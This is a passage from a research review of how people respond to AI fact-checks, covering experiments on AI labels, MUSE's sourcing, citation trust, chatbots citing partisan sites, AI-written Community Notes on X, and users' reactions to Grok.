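The order fits Hegemann's argument that AI has become familiar since 2020. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and a warning from "computer algorithms" probably meant something different to readers who had never talked to an AI.

The year may not be the whole explanation, because the experiments differ in other ways too. In the 2020 experiment, people said whether they would share a headline, whereas Hegemann counted what its participants did in the feed. Some of the 2020 headlines were satirical, and participants said they would share fake stories mostly because they were funny, so a warning that a story was false would give them little reason not to share it. Republicans were also only part of the sample, which the researchers divided among several labels, so chance could account for much of the 8.1%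 rise.

The Colorado and Hegemann results for conservatives may not really conflict. Hegemann found a gap of 1.3 points between AI and fact-checkers, which the Colorado experiment, with 370 people, could easily have missed. The finding that AI works better with progressives is less secure, because the AI warning worked no better than the other warnings among the 1,108 liberals in Horne's sample.

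### Does an AI label reduce partisan bias?

If readers see AI as neutral, crediting a correction to AI should help most when the correction is politically unwelcome. The University of Florida's *Using Alternative Sources to Decrease Partisan Biases in the Fact-Checking Process* describes how Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang tested this with 645 Democrats and Republicans. Each participant read a simulated Facebook post with false information about one of the two parties, then a correction credited to human experts, AI, a crowd of users, or experts working with AI.

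Participants rated corrections that cleared the other party (for example, telling a Democrat that a damaging claim about Republicans was false) as less credible than corrections that defended their own side. This is motivated reasoning, which means judging information by whether it suits one's existing loyalties. The bias was significantly smaller when the correction came from AI or a crowd than when it came from experts.

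The AI label did not make the correction more credible overall. The correction's average rating was 3.89 when attributed to AI and 3.86 when attributed to experts, a difference well within what chance could produce. It was lowest, at 3.66, when attributed to users. The AI label did change how evenly the two sides accepted the correction.

The bias returned when the label credited experts along with AI. Partisans resisted these corrections about as much as those from experts alone, except for people who strongly believed that AI is fair. The joint label did well in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where participants rated the quality of corrections on health and social topics. Naming an expert may reassure readers about the judgment behind a correction, but also make partisans wonder whose side the expert is on.

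Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor later found a similar pattern, according to the University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*. Participants read a false post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 that blamed one of the parties, followed by a correction from human scientists or from AI. The partisan gap in how credible they found the correction was smaller when it came from AI.

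People who see a correction as less biased do not necessarily change their beliefs more. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 participants in total. They presented fact-checks as either human work or work involving AI, which had written the check or retrieved one written by people. Fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew about the AI, even among readers who had no positive view of AI beforehand. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in the AI-assisted checks. This is the best evidence that the label makes little difference to a correction's effect, because the experiments had many participants and measured discernment directly.

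Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, reached a stronger conclusion in favour of AI, but their design cannot support it. They gave 1,000 participants 21 political headlines, some with an assessment by ChatGPT and others with ratings from Ground News, which classifies the political leaning of news coverage. Conservatives discounted the Ground News ratings, while ChatGPT's assessments had a fairly even effect across the political spectrum. But ChatGPT assessed whether a headline was accurate, and the Ground News ratings showed only political leaning, so the result does not show what an AI label does on its own.

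### What people say and what they follow

AI fact-checks look weaker in surveys than in experiments. Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic interventions matter*, asked 1,003 American adults in March 2022 to rate from 1 to 7 how effective they thought labels from four sources were. Fact-checkers scored 4.24, news media 4.12, algorithms 4.02 and other users 3.88. Algorithms scored significantly lower than fact-checkers, but not significantly differently from news media or other users. Republicans rated every kind of label lower than Democrats did.

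The survey took place before ChatGPT existed, and its question was about labels in general. Participants had seen an example of a label but did not have to decide whether to believe a post. People's opinions about which label ought to work are a poor guide to which label changes their minds.

In *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), Lim and Perrault showed 16 headlines to 527 Singapore residents in a simulated WhatsApp chat. A chatbot labelled each headline true or false and either attributed the check to the government, the newspaper The Straits Times or an AI system, or gave no source. Half the labels were deliberately wrong.

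| Source named | Stated trust (1 to 7) | How often people followed the label |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 5.45 | 58% |
| News outlet | 5.01 | 61% |
| AI system | 4.51 | 68% |
| None | | 61% |

Participants said they trusted AI the least but followed it the most. The headlines may explain part of this, since all of them came from the government's own fact-checking site and many concerned government policy. A government label therefore often meant the government was judging claims about itself. Lim and Perrault suggest that this made the government's labels look less impartial, even to people who trusted the government as a source of news.

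The AI's extra influence did not make people more accurate overall. Of all the sources, the AI led to the most accurate judgments of headlines when the labels were right (an average of 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 4) and the least accurate when they were wrong (2.33). Half the labels were wrong, so average accuracy was about the same for every source.

The survey by Jia and Lee doesn't contradict the finding that AI labels work. People may say that experts know best because that seems the responsible answer, and still respond to an AI label when they see one.

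### Reasons, topics and the AI's origin

The kind of argument in a correction can change how much the source matters. Chen, Dai and Mou (2026), in *AI Claims Authority*, credited corrections to a person, an AI or both, and based each correction on either evidence or authority. The AI lost credibility when it relied on authority, though less so with people who held strong machine heuristic beliefs. Like an appeal to authority, a bare verdict with an AI label gives readers no evidence, so their opinion of AI may matter more there than in a reply that cites reports. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same verdict from the same sources, with and without reasons, and measuring belief in the post.

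There is less evidence on whether the effect depends on the topic. Zhang and colleagues unexpectedly found that corrections on social topics triggered the machine heuristic more than corrections on health did. Neutrality may matter more on disputed subjects, which would fit the smaller partisan bias that Chung and colleagues found. But Horne used headlines on all kinds of subjects and still found that AI had an advantage among people who distrusted the news, so the advantage is not limited to politics.

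People's responses also depend on which country an AI is said to come from. In *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, Chua and Han (2026) had 139 people in Singapore rate a fake health post, then rate it again with a label saying that a "U.S.-based" or "China-based" AI model, depending on the group, had marked it as fake. The post's credibility fell from 4.32 to 1.54 on a five-point scale. The size of the fall depended on the country named, largely because participants did not find the two models equally credible. The overall fall is an unreliable estimate of the labels' effect because some participants were recruited through others and nobody rated the post twice without a label. The difference between the two groups is more informative because they differed only in the country on the label.

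AI fact-checks in social media replies come from named products such as Grok, whose name divided Americans by party in the experiment by Renault and colleagues. Experiments with generic AI labels therefore probably overstate how neutral Grok looks to Democrats, and they apply better to platforms that add their own unbranded AI warnings.

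## Do the articles an AI links to make people believe it?

Links make people trust an AI's answer somewhat more, mainly because of their presence rather than their content. In experiments that changed only the links, even broken or unrelated ones raised trust. Those experiments used ordinary questions, though, not social media posts. The fullest evidence on posts comes from tests of MUSE, a program that chooses its sources with unusual care.

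### How MUSE chooses its sources

Zhou, Sharma and colleagues built MUSE around GPT-4 in *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* (2024), and reported further tests in a 2026 version of the paper. MUSE first has the model turn a post into several search queries, which leaves out emojis and opinions and separates multiple claims. If the post has pictures, other software describes them, including any visible text and the names of public figures.

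MUSE sends the queries to Google, compares the text and images of each result with the post, and drops pages that are not similar enough. The researchers set the cutoff by labelling 100 pages by hand and choosing a level that let no irrelevant page through. They had noticed that loosely related pages made the model invent more.

MUSE then ranks the remaining pages by publisher, using Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for factual reliability and political slant. It keeps only publishers that the site rates at least "mostly factual" and either places near the political centre or calls "pro-science". The 2,445 publishers that qualify are divided into three tiers. The top tier has 118, including Nature and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The middle tier has most of the rest, including Britannica, and the bottom tier has 204, including Forbes and USA Today.

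MUSE reads the pages from the top tier down and pulls out passages that refute the post or add missing context. It stops when two pages refute the post or when it runs out of credible pages. GPT-4 then writes a short reply from these passages and lists the links. This takes about two minutes and costs about 20 cents per post.

The stopping rule suits false posts better than true ones. MUSE stops searching after two refutations but not after any number of confirmations, and its instructions for extracting evidence cover only passages that refute the post or show it to be cherry-picked. It can still call a post accurate, and Zhou and colleagues give an example in which it confirmed a claim about new business applications. But only 3% of the posts they tested it on were fully accurate, so the results below give little evidence of how well it confirms true ones.

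### What fact-checkers thought of the replies

The test used 247 posts on X from February 2021 to February 2023. Ten people with fact-checking experience compared MUSE's replies with GPT-4's and with two Community Notes per post, one that raters had found very helpful and one with an average score. The experts did not know who or what had written each reply. MUSE could use only pages published before the post, whereas the note writers wrote an average of 14 hours after the post.

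| | MUSE | Highly rated notes | GPT-4 alone | Average notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Sorted every claim correctly | 61% | 26% | 38% | 17% |
| Explanation fully accurate | 70% | 55% | 47% | 37% |

Copying from professional fact-checkers explains little of MUSE's lead. MUSE cited a related fact-check for only 16% of the posts, and its average score on the rest was still 8.0.

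Length may explain more of the difference in scores. A Community Note can have at most 280 characters, with each link counting as one, while MUSE's replies often ran to several full sentences. The experts scored replies partly on how complete and informative they were, which favours longer replies. MUSE also had instructions to open with the words "This tweet is", so an expert who had read a few replies might have guessed which came from the same program.

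### How many links were broken or irrelevant?

MUSE's largest advantage over GPT-4 was in its links. Without web search, a model must write web addresses from memory, and many of them do not exist. The experts opened every link and judged whether the page was relevant to the reply. Software checked the links from GPT-5.5, a much newer model that Zhou and colleagues also ran without search.

| | Links that opened | Opened links that were relevant | Broken or irrelevant overall |
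|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without search | 51% | 76% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 without search | 70% | 81% | 43% |
| MUSE | nearly 100% | 96% | 2% to 4% |

The last column combines the other two. For GPT-4, 0.51 × 0.76 gives 39% usable links, so 61% were unusable. The experts' ratings imply that about 4% of MUSE's links were unusable, and the researchers give 2% when they compare it with GPT-5.5. The figure for GPT-5.5 may make it look better than it is, because the software counted a page as relevant if its wording was loosely similar to the reply's. A page on the right subject can pass that test without supporting the claim.

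Grok and Perplexity search the web, so they should invent far fewer addresses than this. But search does not guarantee good evidence. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, OpenAI's search-enabled models improved only moderately in the PolitiFact test. Less than a third of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren collected named a source.

### Did MUSE change readers' minds?

Zhou and colleagues then recruited 988 Americans, matched to the population by sex, age and party. Each person rated a post on seven-point scales, read one reply to it, and rated the post again. After a reply from MUSE, the average belief that a misleading post was misleading rose from 4.5 to 4.9. GPT-4's replies and both kinds of Community Note produced no significant change. None of the replies affected people's willingness to share the post, which was already low, at about 2 out of 7.

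A rise of 0.4 is about 7% of the scale's range. The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise may come from asking people a second time. The study also doesn't show that MUSE persuaded people more than the notes did, because one change can be statistically significant when a slightly smaller one isn't.

The researchers told some participants whether a person or an AI had written the reply and did not tell others. Belief that the post was misleading averaged 4.7 among those who were not told and 4.4 among those who were. Hiding the source mainly helped the weaker replies, which were GPT-4's and the average notes. MUSE's replies and the highly rated notes worked about as well either way, which suggests that readers rely on the source label when the correction is unconvincing.

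These results don't isolate the effect of the links, because MUSE's text was also better, which could have influenced readers too. The experts found 74% of its replies completely factual, compared with 45% of GPT-4's, and rated them more informative and more relevant to the post.

Two details suggest that links were not the main reason people believed the AI's replies. Most Community Notes contain a link, yet even the highly rated ones did not change beliefs significantly. Participants also rated GPT-4's replies 6% above the average notes for trustworthiness and MUSE's 8% above them, although about half of GPT-4's links did not work. The dead links seem to have reduced trust in GPT-4 very little. A proper test would show people the same reply with its own links, with no links, and with someone else's links.

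### Experiments that changed only the links

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect people's trust in ChatGPT's answers. Each of the 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got pages that a search engine had found for each answer, while others got random links from other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages.

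Citations raised trust even when they were random, though random ones raised it less. Five citations did no better than one. The effect was small. Based on the statistics Ding and colleagues report, the number of citations accounts for about 0.7% of the variation in ratings. The test behind that figure treats each person's ten answers as unrelated, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

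In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 Americans saw Google's AI Overviews answer nine questions on subjects such as gun control, immigration and vaccines. Adding links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them. Invalid links, including broken and invented ones, raised trust as much as accurate ones did. The links had a stronger effect on people with less education.

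The two experiments differ on whether bad links are worse than good ones, probably because they used different kinds of bad links. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, anyone who hovered over a random citation saw an address unrelated to the question, whereas an invented link can look plausible until someone opens it.

If links make an assistant's right and wrong verdicts more persuasive to the same degree, they increase both the good and the harm it does, but they don't change how accurate it must be to help people on balance.

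Neither experiment used social media posts or compared a trusted outlet with a partisan one. There seem to be no tests that change only the links in an AI's reply to a post. The chatbots that He and colleagues built come closest, but they differed in more than the outlets they cited.

### Why people leave links unopened

Links could still help readers catch errors, but people seldom open them. Ding and colleagues recorded a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation to see its address, which takes less effort than opening the page. Participants did so for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%, though 42% of participants checked at least once in ten questions. Those who checked an answer's citations trusted the answer less, perhaps because they already doubted it. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than they trusted answers with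 no citations.

People describe themselves as more careful when asked. For *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI chatbots at least once a month. Almost 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the AI's sources and searching online were among the most common methods. This is compatible with the mouse records, because a person who checks one answer in ten does verify some of the time. People also said they were more likely to check in certain situations, such as before passing information on (52%) or when the stakes were high (39%).

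Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29, whose comments help explain the gap. They valued sources highly but found checking them tiring, and one said she would skip it if she was in a rush. Some had followed links to websites that did not exist. One said that the presence of a link made "it seem like they actually went in and did research". A reader who thinks this way takes the link as proof that someone has already checked, and has less reason to open it.

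In the third part of the study, 5,151 people each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer, right or wrong, about plant care, physics or a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots included source icons, others showed the chatbot's confidence, and some had neither. The icons had at most a small effect on trust, and answers with icons were often rated no differently from answers with neither signal. People were also poor at spotting errors, rating the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the icons no longer affected their ratings.

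Participants couldn't click the icons in the screenshots, so the experiment tested only the effect of how sources look. People behave differently when they can read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to accept an AI's verdict on a claim or ask for more research. Two pieces of evidence were in boxes on the same page, and one click revealed the text. In every condition, participants named the evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used it less when the AI also gave an explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed weak.

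The experiment didn't name the outlets, and participants tried to guess from the text how reliable each source was. People apparently want to know both what a source says and who published it. The experiment measured what people found useful when they had to make a decision, which is very different from scrolling through a feed. Still, it suggests an easy way to improve AI fact-checks, which is to quote the sentence that settles the claim next to the link. The young chatbot users also asked for these quotes.

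Links to good sources may help even when people don't open them. *Show me the evidence* describes an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, yet accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI listed sources. But the researchers in that experiment had chosen only high-quality pages, so the AI's wrong answers appeared with links to sources that readers had good reason to trust and that contradicted those answers. An assistant that picks its own sources may not choose such pages.

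### Do less biased sources help?

*References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 41,128 Community Notes written between October 2022 and June 2023, and 2.8 million ratings of them. About 89% of the notes contained a link. The odds that a rater found a note helpful were 2.70 times as high if it had one, the largest effect measured in the study. At that ratio, if half of raters would find a note helpful without a link, about 73% would find it helpful with one.

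The choice of outlet mattered much less. Using the same publisher ratings as MUSE, Solovev and Pröllochs found that a note linking to a highly biased site was about 7% less likely to earn a helpful rating than one linking to a site with little bias. In the example, that would lower 73% to about 68%. Raters penalised left-leaning sources (3.8%) more than right-leaning ones (1.5%), although notes linked to left-leaning sources far more often.

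Notes that linked to professional fact-checks were the most likely to be rated helpful, followed by those that linked to social media posts, public authorities and news outlets. Links to scientific papers lowered a note's chances, perhaps because few raters can quickly judge from a paper whether a post is wrong.

These are patterns in existing notes, so they do not show that adding a link makes a note more convincing. People who find a source probably write better notes in other ways too, and Solovev and Pröllochs could adjust only for things like length, tone and readability. Raters were also judging the note, not the post. The measure was the share of votes that rated a note helpful, not the score X uses to publish notes, so the preference for fact-checkers' links could come largely from raters on one side. Horne's finding that people who distrust the news discount fact-checkers makes that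 plausible.

### When the sources are partisan

Readers who judge a link by its appearance depend on the assistant to choose well, and some website owners now write for the assistants. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes tests by The Washington Post of how chatbots answered questions about the 2026 US elections. ChatGPT cited a site called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. One man runs the site, which he built with AI to influence such answers. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on nonprofit voter guides but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

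ChatGPT has also cited pro-Democratic sites that look like local newspapers, according to Huo's NPR report, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), reports that 19 answers about competitive House races, roughly half of those NPR collected, included at least one article from the network. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about him. NPR could not find out who ran the site.

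The quick check that most readers make won't catch a site with a name like the Kalamazoo Beacon. Hovering over the link shows what looks like a small-town paper, and readers would have to open the site and look at several stories to notice that they are all about one candidate. The colour-coded badges on He and colleagues' chatbots would help only if somebody had already rated the site.

These tests concerned voting questions, and an assistant checking a viral post may choose its sources differently. Questions about a single House race are also unusually prone to this problem because few independent outlets write about them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* gives a similar explanation for why chatbots cite websites linked to the Kremlin. Its small-scale analysis found little evidence that Russian sites had deliberately manipulated the chatbots, which may have cited those sites because no credible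 source had covered the subject. If that explanation is right, the risk is lowest for a national claim that dozens of newsrooms have covered and highest for an obscure or very recent one.

Other tests also suggest that assistants are not generally prone to citing propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a comparison done with the ratings company NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines and cited state-controlled and state-aligned outlets about as often. But matching search engines on citations is a low standard, because an assistant turns the pages it finds into a verdict, while a search engine shows the reader ten results to choose from.

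The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* describes another, milder form of poor sourcing, in which chatbots cite syndicated or AI-summarised copies of articles rather than the originals. Two links may then lead to the same reporting, which would weaken any rule like MUSE's that treats two pages as enough. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four leading chatbots and found that 90% of the answers about elections fell short on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines three kinds of failure, so it does not show how often the sources were at fault.

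A list of approved publishers would keep out most of these sites, because a filter like MUSE's blocks any new site without a rating. It also blocks honest local papers that nobody has rated, and if those are the only ones covering the race, MUSE has nothing to cite. Zhou and colleagues say MUSE should express uncertainty in such cases and give examples where it does, but they did not test how reliably it identifies these cases.

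## How do people on the platform react to AI corrections?

The experiments described so far showed recruited participants a correction and asked what they thought. On X, researchers can observe how people react to corrections they come across in the middle of an argument. Volunteers who rate Community Notes find AI-written notes at least as helpful as human-written ones, but some users argue with Grok or accuse it of bias when it contradicts them.

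### Why X showed fewer of the AI's notes

Li and Bakker ran their AI note writer from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, and it submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on posts in the same set. In total, 42,521 contributors submitted 108,169 ratings of the AI and human notes. X labels AI notes, so raters could tell them apart.

X showed 13.07% of the AI's notes to the public and 18.02% of the human ones. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the AI had to wait for users to flag a post and the volunteers did not. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were posted before the AI's. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. X's scoring formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings, so a late note may not be shown even if most of its raters like it.

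Li and Bakker's counts make it possible to split the notes by how many ratings they received.

| | AI notes | Share shown | Human notes | Share shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more ratings | 680 | 27.9% | 858 | 27.0% |
| Fewer than 30 ratings | 934 | 2.2% | 474 | 1.7% |
| All notes | 1,614 | 13.1% | 1,332 | 18.0% |

The AI did slightly better than humans both on notes with fewer than 30 ratings and on notes with 30 or more. It did worse overall because 58% of its notes had fewer than 30 ratings, compared with 36% of the human notes, and X shows very few such notes, whoever wrote them.

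The split may favor the AI, since the number of ratings depends on more than timing. A note that early raters like becomes visible and then collects more ratings. A cleaner comparison uses AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, which had similar numbers of ratings. X showed 21.6% of these AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones. Only 190 AI notes had a human note that close in time, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that the AI notes' late start accounts for most of the gap.

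AI notes also failed less badly. Raters pushed 4.1% of human notes into the "not helpful" category, compared with 1.1% of the AI's.

### How the left, centre and right rated the notes

Li and Bakker avoid the timing problem in their main analysis by looking at individual ratings instead of X's final decision. They sorted raters into left, neutral and right, using the viewpoint score that the Community Notes algorithm estimates from each person's past ratings. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were "helpful" or "not helpful".

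| Raters | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: not helpful | Human notes: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

All three groups preferred the AI's notes, by about 11 points on the left, 13 in the centre and 6 on the right.

They also fitted a regression to the ratings, coded as 1, 0.5 or 0, which allows for some notes being better than others and some raters being more generous. In this equation the AI's advantage depends on the rater's viewpoint number, v, which is negative on the left and positive on the right:

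AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v²

For a rater in the exact centre, an AI note scores 0.104 higher than a human one, or about ten percentage points. The advantage is 0.100 for a rater left of centre at v = −0.5, but 0.013 for one right of centre at v = +0.5. It disappears at about −1 on the left and +0.55 on the right. A version of the equation that uses the three groups gives similar advantages of 0.098 in the centre, 0.095 on the left and 0.012 on the right.

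The AI's lead among raters on the right is therefore close to zero in the equation but six points in the table, probably because the table counts every note equally, while notes with many ratings have more influence on the equation. Li and Bakker describe the AI's notes as more popular across the political spectrum. That is well supported for the left and centre, but it is safer to say that raters on the right liked the AI's notes about as much as the volunteers'.

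A different set of people rated each note, which could also distort the comparison. Li and Bakker kept only the 13,721 ratings from people who had rated every note on a post and ran X's scoring formula again. AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Using these scores, X would have shown 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both percentages are very low because only about eight ratings per note remained.

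These raters were similar to the others in their politics and generosity. But the data don't show which note each person read first, and someone who has just learned the facts from one note may see the next one differently.

The AI's lead is smaller in direct comparisons. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time, the AI's was higher 15.8% of the time and the human's was higher 13.2% of the time. Li and Bakker also compared X's own scores for notes on the same post. The AI's note won 52.3% of these pairs, but only 46.4% when every post counted equally, and neither figure is clearly different from 50%. X's scores include a penalty for late notes, which biases this comparison against the AI. The results support a modest advantage for AI notes in people's ratings, but none in how many notes reach the public.

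Helpfulness ratings come from volunteers who signed up to judge notes, and the ratings don't measure whether people believe the post.

### What raters liked, and what annoyed them

Contributors can attach tags to a rating to explain it, and 88.1% of the ratings had at least one tag. Among people who found a note at least somewhat helpful, 58.2% praised the AI's sources and 51.2% praised the volunteers' sources. Among those with complaints, 15.4% called the AI's notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22.3% for the volunteers' notes.

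Volunteers linked to X posts more often than the AI did (18.7% of notes versus 4.2%), while the AI linked more often to Reuters (7.7% versus 1.6%). The AI's notes were also longer, averaging 36 words instead of 27, and harder to read. These differences explain little of the AI's advantage. When Li and Bakker accounted for length, number of links, readability and tone, the advantage in the centre fell only from 0.104 to 0.088.

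Raters with complaints were about equally likely to call AI and human notes incorrect (24.0% and 22.6%). AI notes drew fewer complaints overall, but the tags don't suggest that the AI's lead comes mainly from getting more facts right.

The complaint that most set the AI's notes apart from the volunteers' was that the note was not needed. Among raters with complaints, 36.6% said this about AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Li and Bakker found that this often happened when the AI took a joke, satire or a personal opinion literally and corrected it. They had tried to prevent this by giving the AI information about the post's author and how the audience reacted.

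The AI's lead also varied by subject. It was largest on health and medicine and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where authoritative sources are easy to find. The AI had little or no lead on posts about AI-generated content. Spotting an AI-generated image takes tools that the program lacked, such as reverse image search or SynthID, Google's system for detecting hidden marks in such images. The lead was also largest on text-only posts, smaller on posts with images and smallest on posts with videos. Li and Bakker treat these breakdowns as exploratory.

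### Do people attack users who bring in Grok?

Correcting a stranger in public often leads to insults, and bringing in Grok may help avoid them. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 replies in which users corrected a false post in their own words with 50 in which they brought in Grok. The posts made claims that fact-checkers had already rejected about stolen elections, vaccines, immigrants and crime, climate change, and supposedly staged mass shootings. Caramancion checked whether each reply drew at least one personal attack on the person making the correction within 24 hours.

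| Subject | Human corrections attacked | Grok corrections attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Election denial | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Staged mass shootings | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Climate change denial | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Immigration and crime | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 36 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The sample is small, with 50 cases in each group, but chance can't explain a gap this wide. Plausible values range from about 58% to 83% for human corrections and from 0% to 6% for those that used Grok. It is less clear whether the two groups of replies differed only in the use of Grok.

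Caramancion counted a reply as a Grok correction even if it only asked Grok whether the claim was true, as in "@grok is this true?" That question doesn't tell anyone that they are wrong, whereas every human correction disputed the claim, supplied contrary facts or called the post false. It would have been fairer to compare questions to Grok with equally mild human replies, such as requests for a source.

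The sampling rule may also have skewed the result. It included only corrections that had received at least one reply, and people who reply to a correction are often angry. The 72% rate therefore applies only to human corrections that drew a reply. If half of all human corrections go unanswered, the rate among all of them would be 36%.

A request to Grok, however, might have met the rule through Grok's own answer, without any human reply that could contain an insult. Caramancion does not report how many of the 50 Grok corrections had a reply from a person, but even a few would make the result meaningful. If people attacked Grok corrections as often as human ones, the chance of finding no attacks among three that had human replies would be 0.28³, or about 2%.

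Caramancion's study makes it plausible that users who ask Grok a question get less abuse than users who tell a stranger they are wrong. Caramancion does not claim that Grok prevents hostility, and notes that tone, wording or audience could also explain the difference. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to Grok and how much to having asked a question.

The study also counted only attacks on the person who made the correction, so it would have missed insults aimed at Grok. Other evidence suggests that Grok receives some of the hostility.

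### What people do when Grok contradicts them

For *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues collected 41,735 English-language exchanges with Grok between 15 August and 17 November 2025. They read about 1,000 of them in full to work out what people expected of Grok, then had a language model sort the whole collection. On a test set, the model agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another.

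Grok's main role was opponent in 12.2% of the exchanges. The researchers describe three ways this happened. Sometimes Grok had sided with one user in an argument and the others turned against it. Sometimes a user tried to correct an error or bias in Grok's answer, often because Grok didn't have the latest news. Less often, a user wanted a civil debate and treated Grok as a worthy rival.

Others attacked Grok's independence or reliability instead of debating. Some said that it served left-wing ideology or had been captured by the mainstream media, often after it had rejected a conspiracy theory. Others accused X of censoring it, called it a servant of Elon Musk or complained that language models make things up. About 5% of exchanges consisted mainly of such attacks.

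Mei and colleagues also labelled what each user was doing, and one exchange could have several labels. Users debated with Grok in 13.5% of exchanges and criticised it in 7.9%, while 3.9% contained praise. Because 78% of the exchanges with criticism were also debates, about 46% of the debates (0.78 × 7.9 ÷ 13.5) included criticism of Grok.

Grok seldom changed its answer just to please the user. It often defended the answer with phrases such as "I stand by the facts" and repeated its evidence. When it acknowledged a mistake, such as relying on a source it now described as biased, it apologised and changed its position.

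People also use Grok against each other. In 19.4% of exchanges, users wanted support for their own side, often opening with a phrase like "isn't it the case that". Some quoted an earlier Grok answer instead of asking for a new one. One user repeatedly asked for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time, and built an argument out of the lists. Caramancion's finding may not hold for users who bring Grok into a thread to win an argument rather than to ask an innocent question.

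Users whose profiles expressed patriotic or conservative views used Grok as an ally in 30.5% of their exchanges and had it as an opponent in 16.9%, compared with 19.4% and 12.2% among all users. They were also among the groups most likely to accuse it of serving someone else. This fits two earlier findings by Renault and colleagues, that Republicans use Grok for fact-checks more often and that Grok rates their posts as false more often. Trust in Grok's name evidently doesn't stop people from criticizing it when they dislike an answer.

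These percentages are shares of all exchanges with Grok, including requests for recipes and song titles, so they don't show how often people reject a correction. They also leave out the most common reactions, because quietly accepting or ignoring a correction leaves no record. The sample includes only posts that Grok answered, so it also misses users who tell the rest of the thread that Grok is useless without tagging it. After 48 hours, 56.9% of Grok's replies had received no reply. Public arguments with Grok therefore show how people object, but the experiments remain the better guide to how many change their minds.

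### Did Grok draw people away from Community Notes?

If users can get an answer from Grok in a minute, they have less reason to ask volunteers for a note or write one themselves. The working paper by Zhou and Hou that Indicator described suggests this has happened. After Grok's launch, every kind of activity on Community Notes fell significantly below the level they had projected from the previous three months.

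This method can't separate Grok's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The baseline months included a change of president in the United States. If those months were unusually busy for Community Notes, the projection was too high and some of the fall would have happened anyway. Three months is also a short period for telling a trend from a temporary peak.

Other counts suggest that Grok explains at most part of the decline in note writers. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note throughout 2024. Growth had come largely from opening the programme to new countries, and it had levelled off by 2024. The number of writers then mostly declined in 2025. But according to Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan*, the average number of people writing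 notes in Japanese rose by 8% that year, even as the programme shrank worldwide. Grok was available to them too, and Mei and colleagues found that Japanese was the third most common language for tagging it. The number of Japanese contributors might have grown faster without Grok, so this does not refute Zhou and Hou, but it does show that the number of writers need not fall after Grok arrives.

Renault and colleagues also suspect that users are switching to assistants, but they say their paper "does not provide evidence of a causal effect".

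*Asking Grok* found no link between the number of Grok requests on a post and its chance of a visible Community Note, and it treats Grok and Community Notes as complementary. Wack and Warren found that people often turn to both at about the same time. On 45.5% of posts with a note, volunteers had written the first one before anyone asked Grok, and the median note came half an hour after the Grok request.

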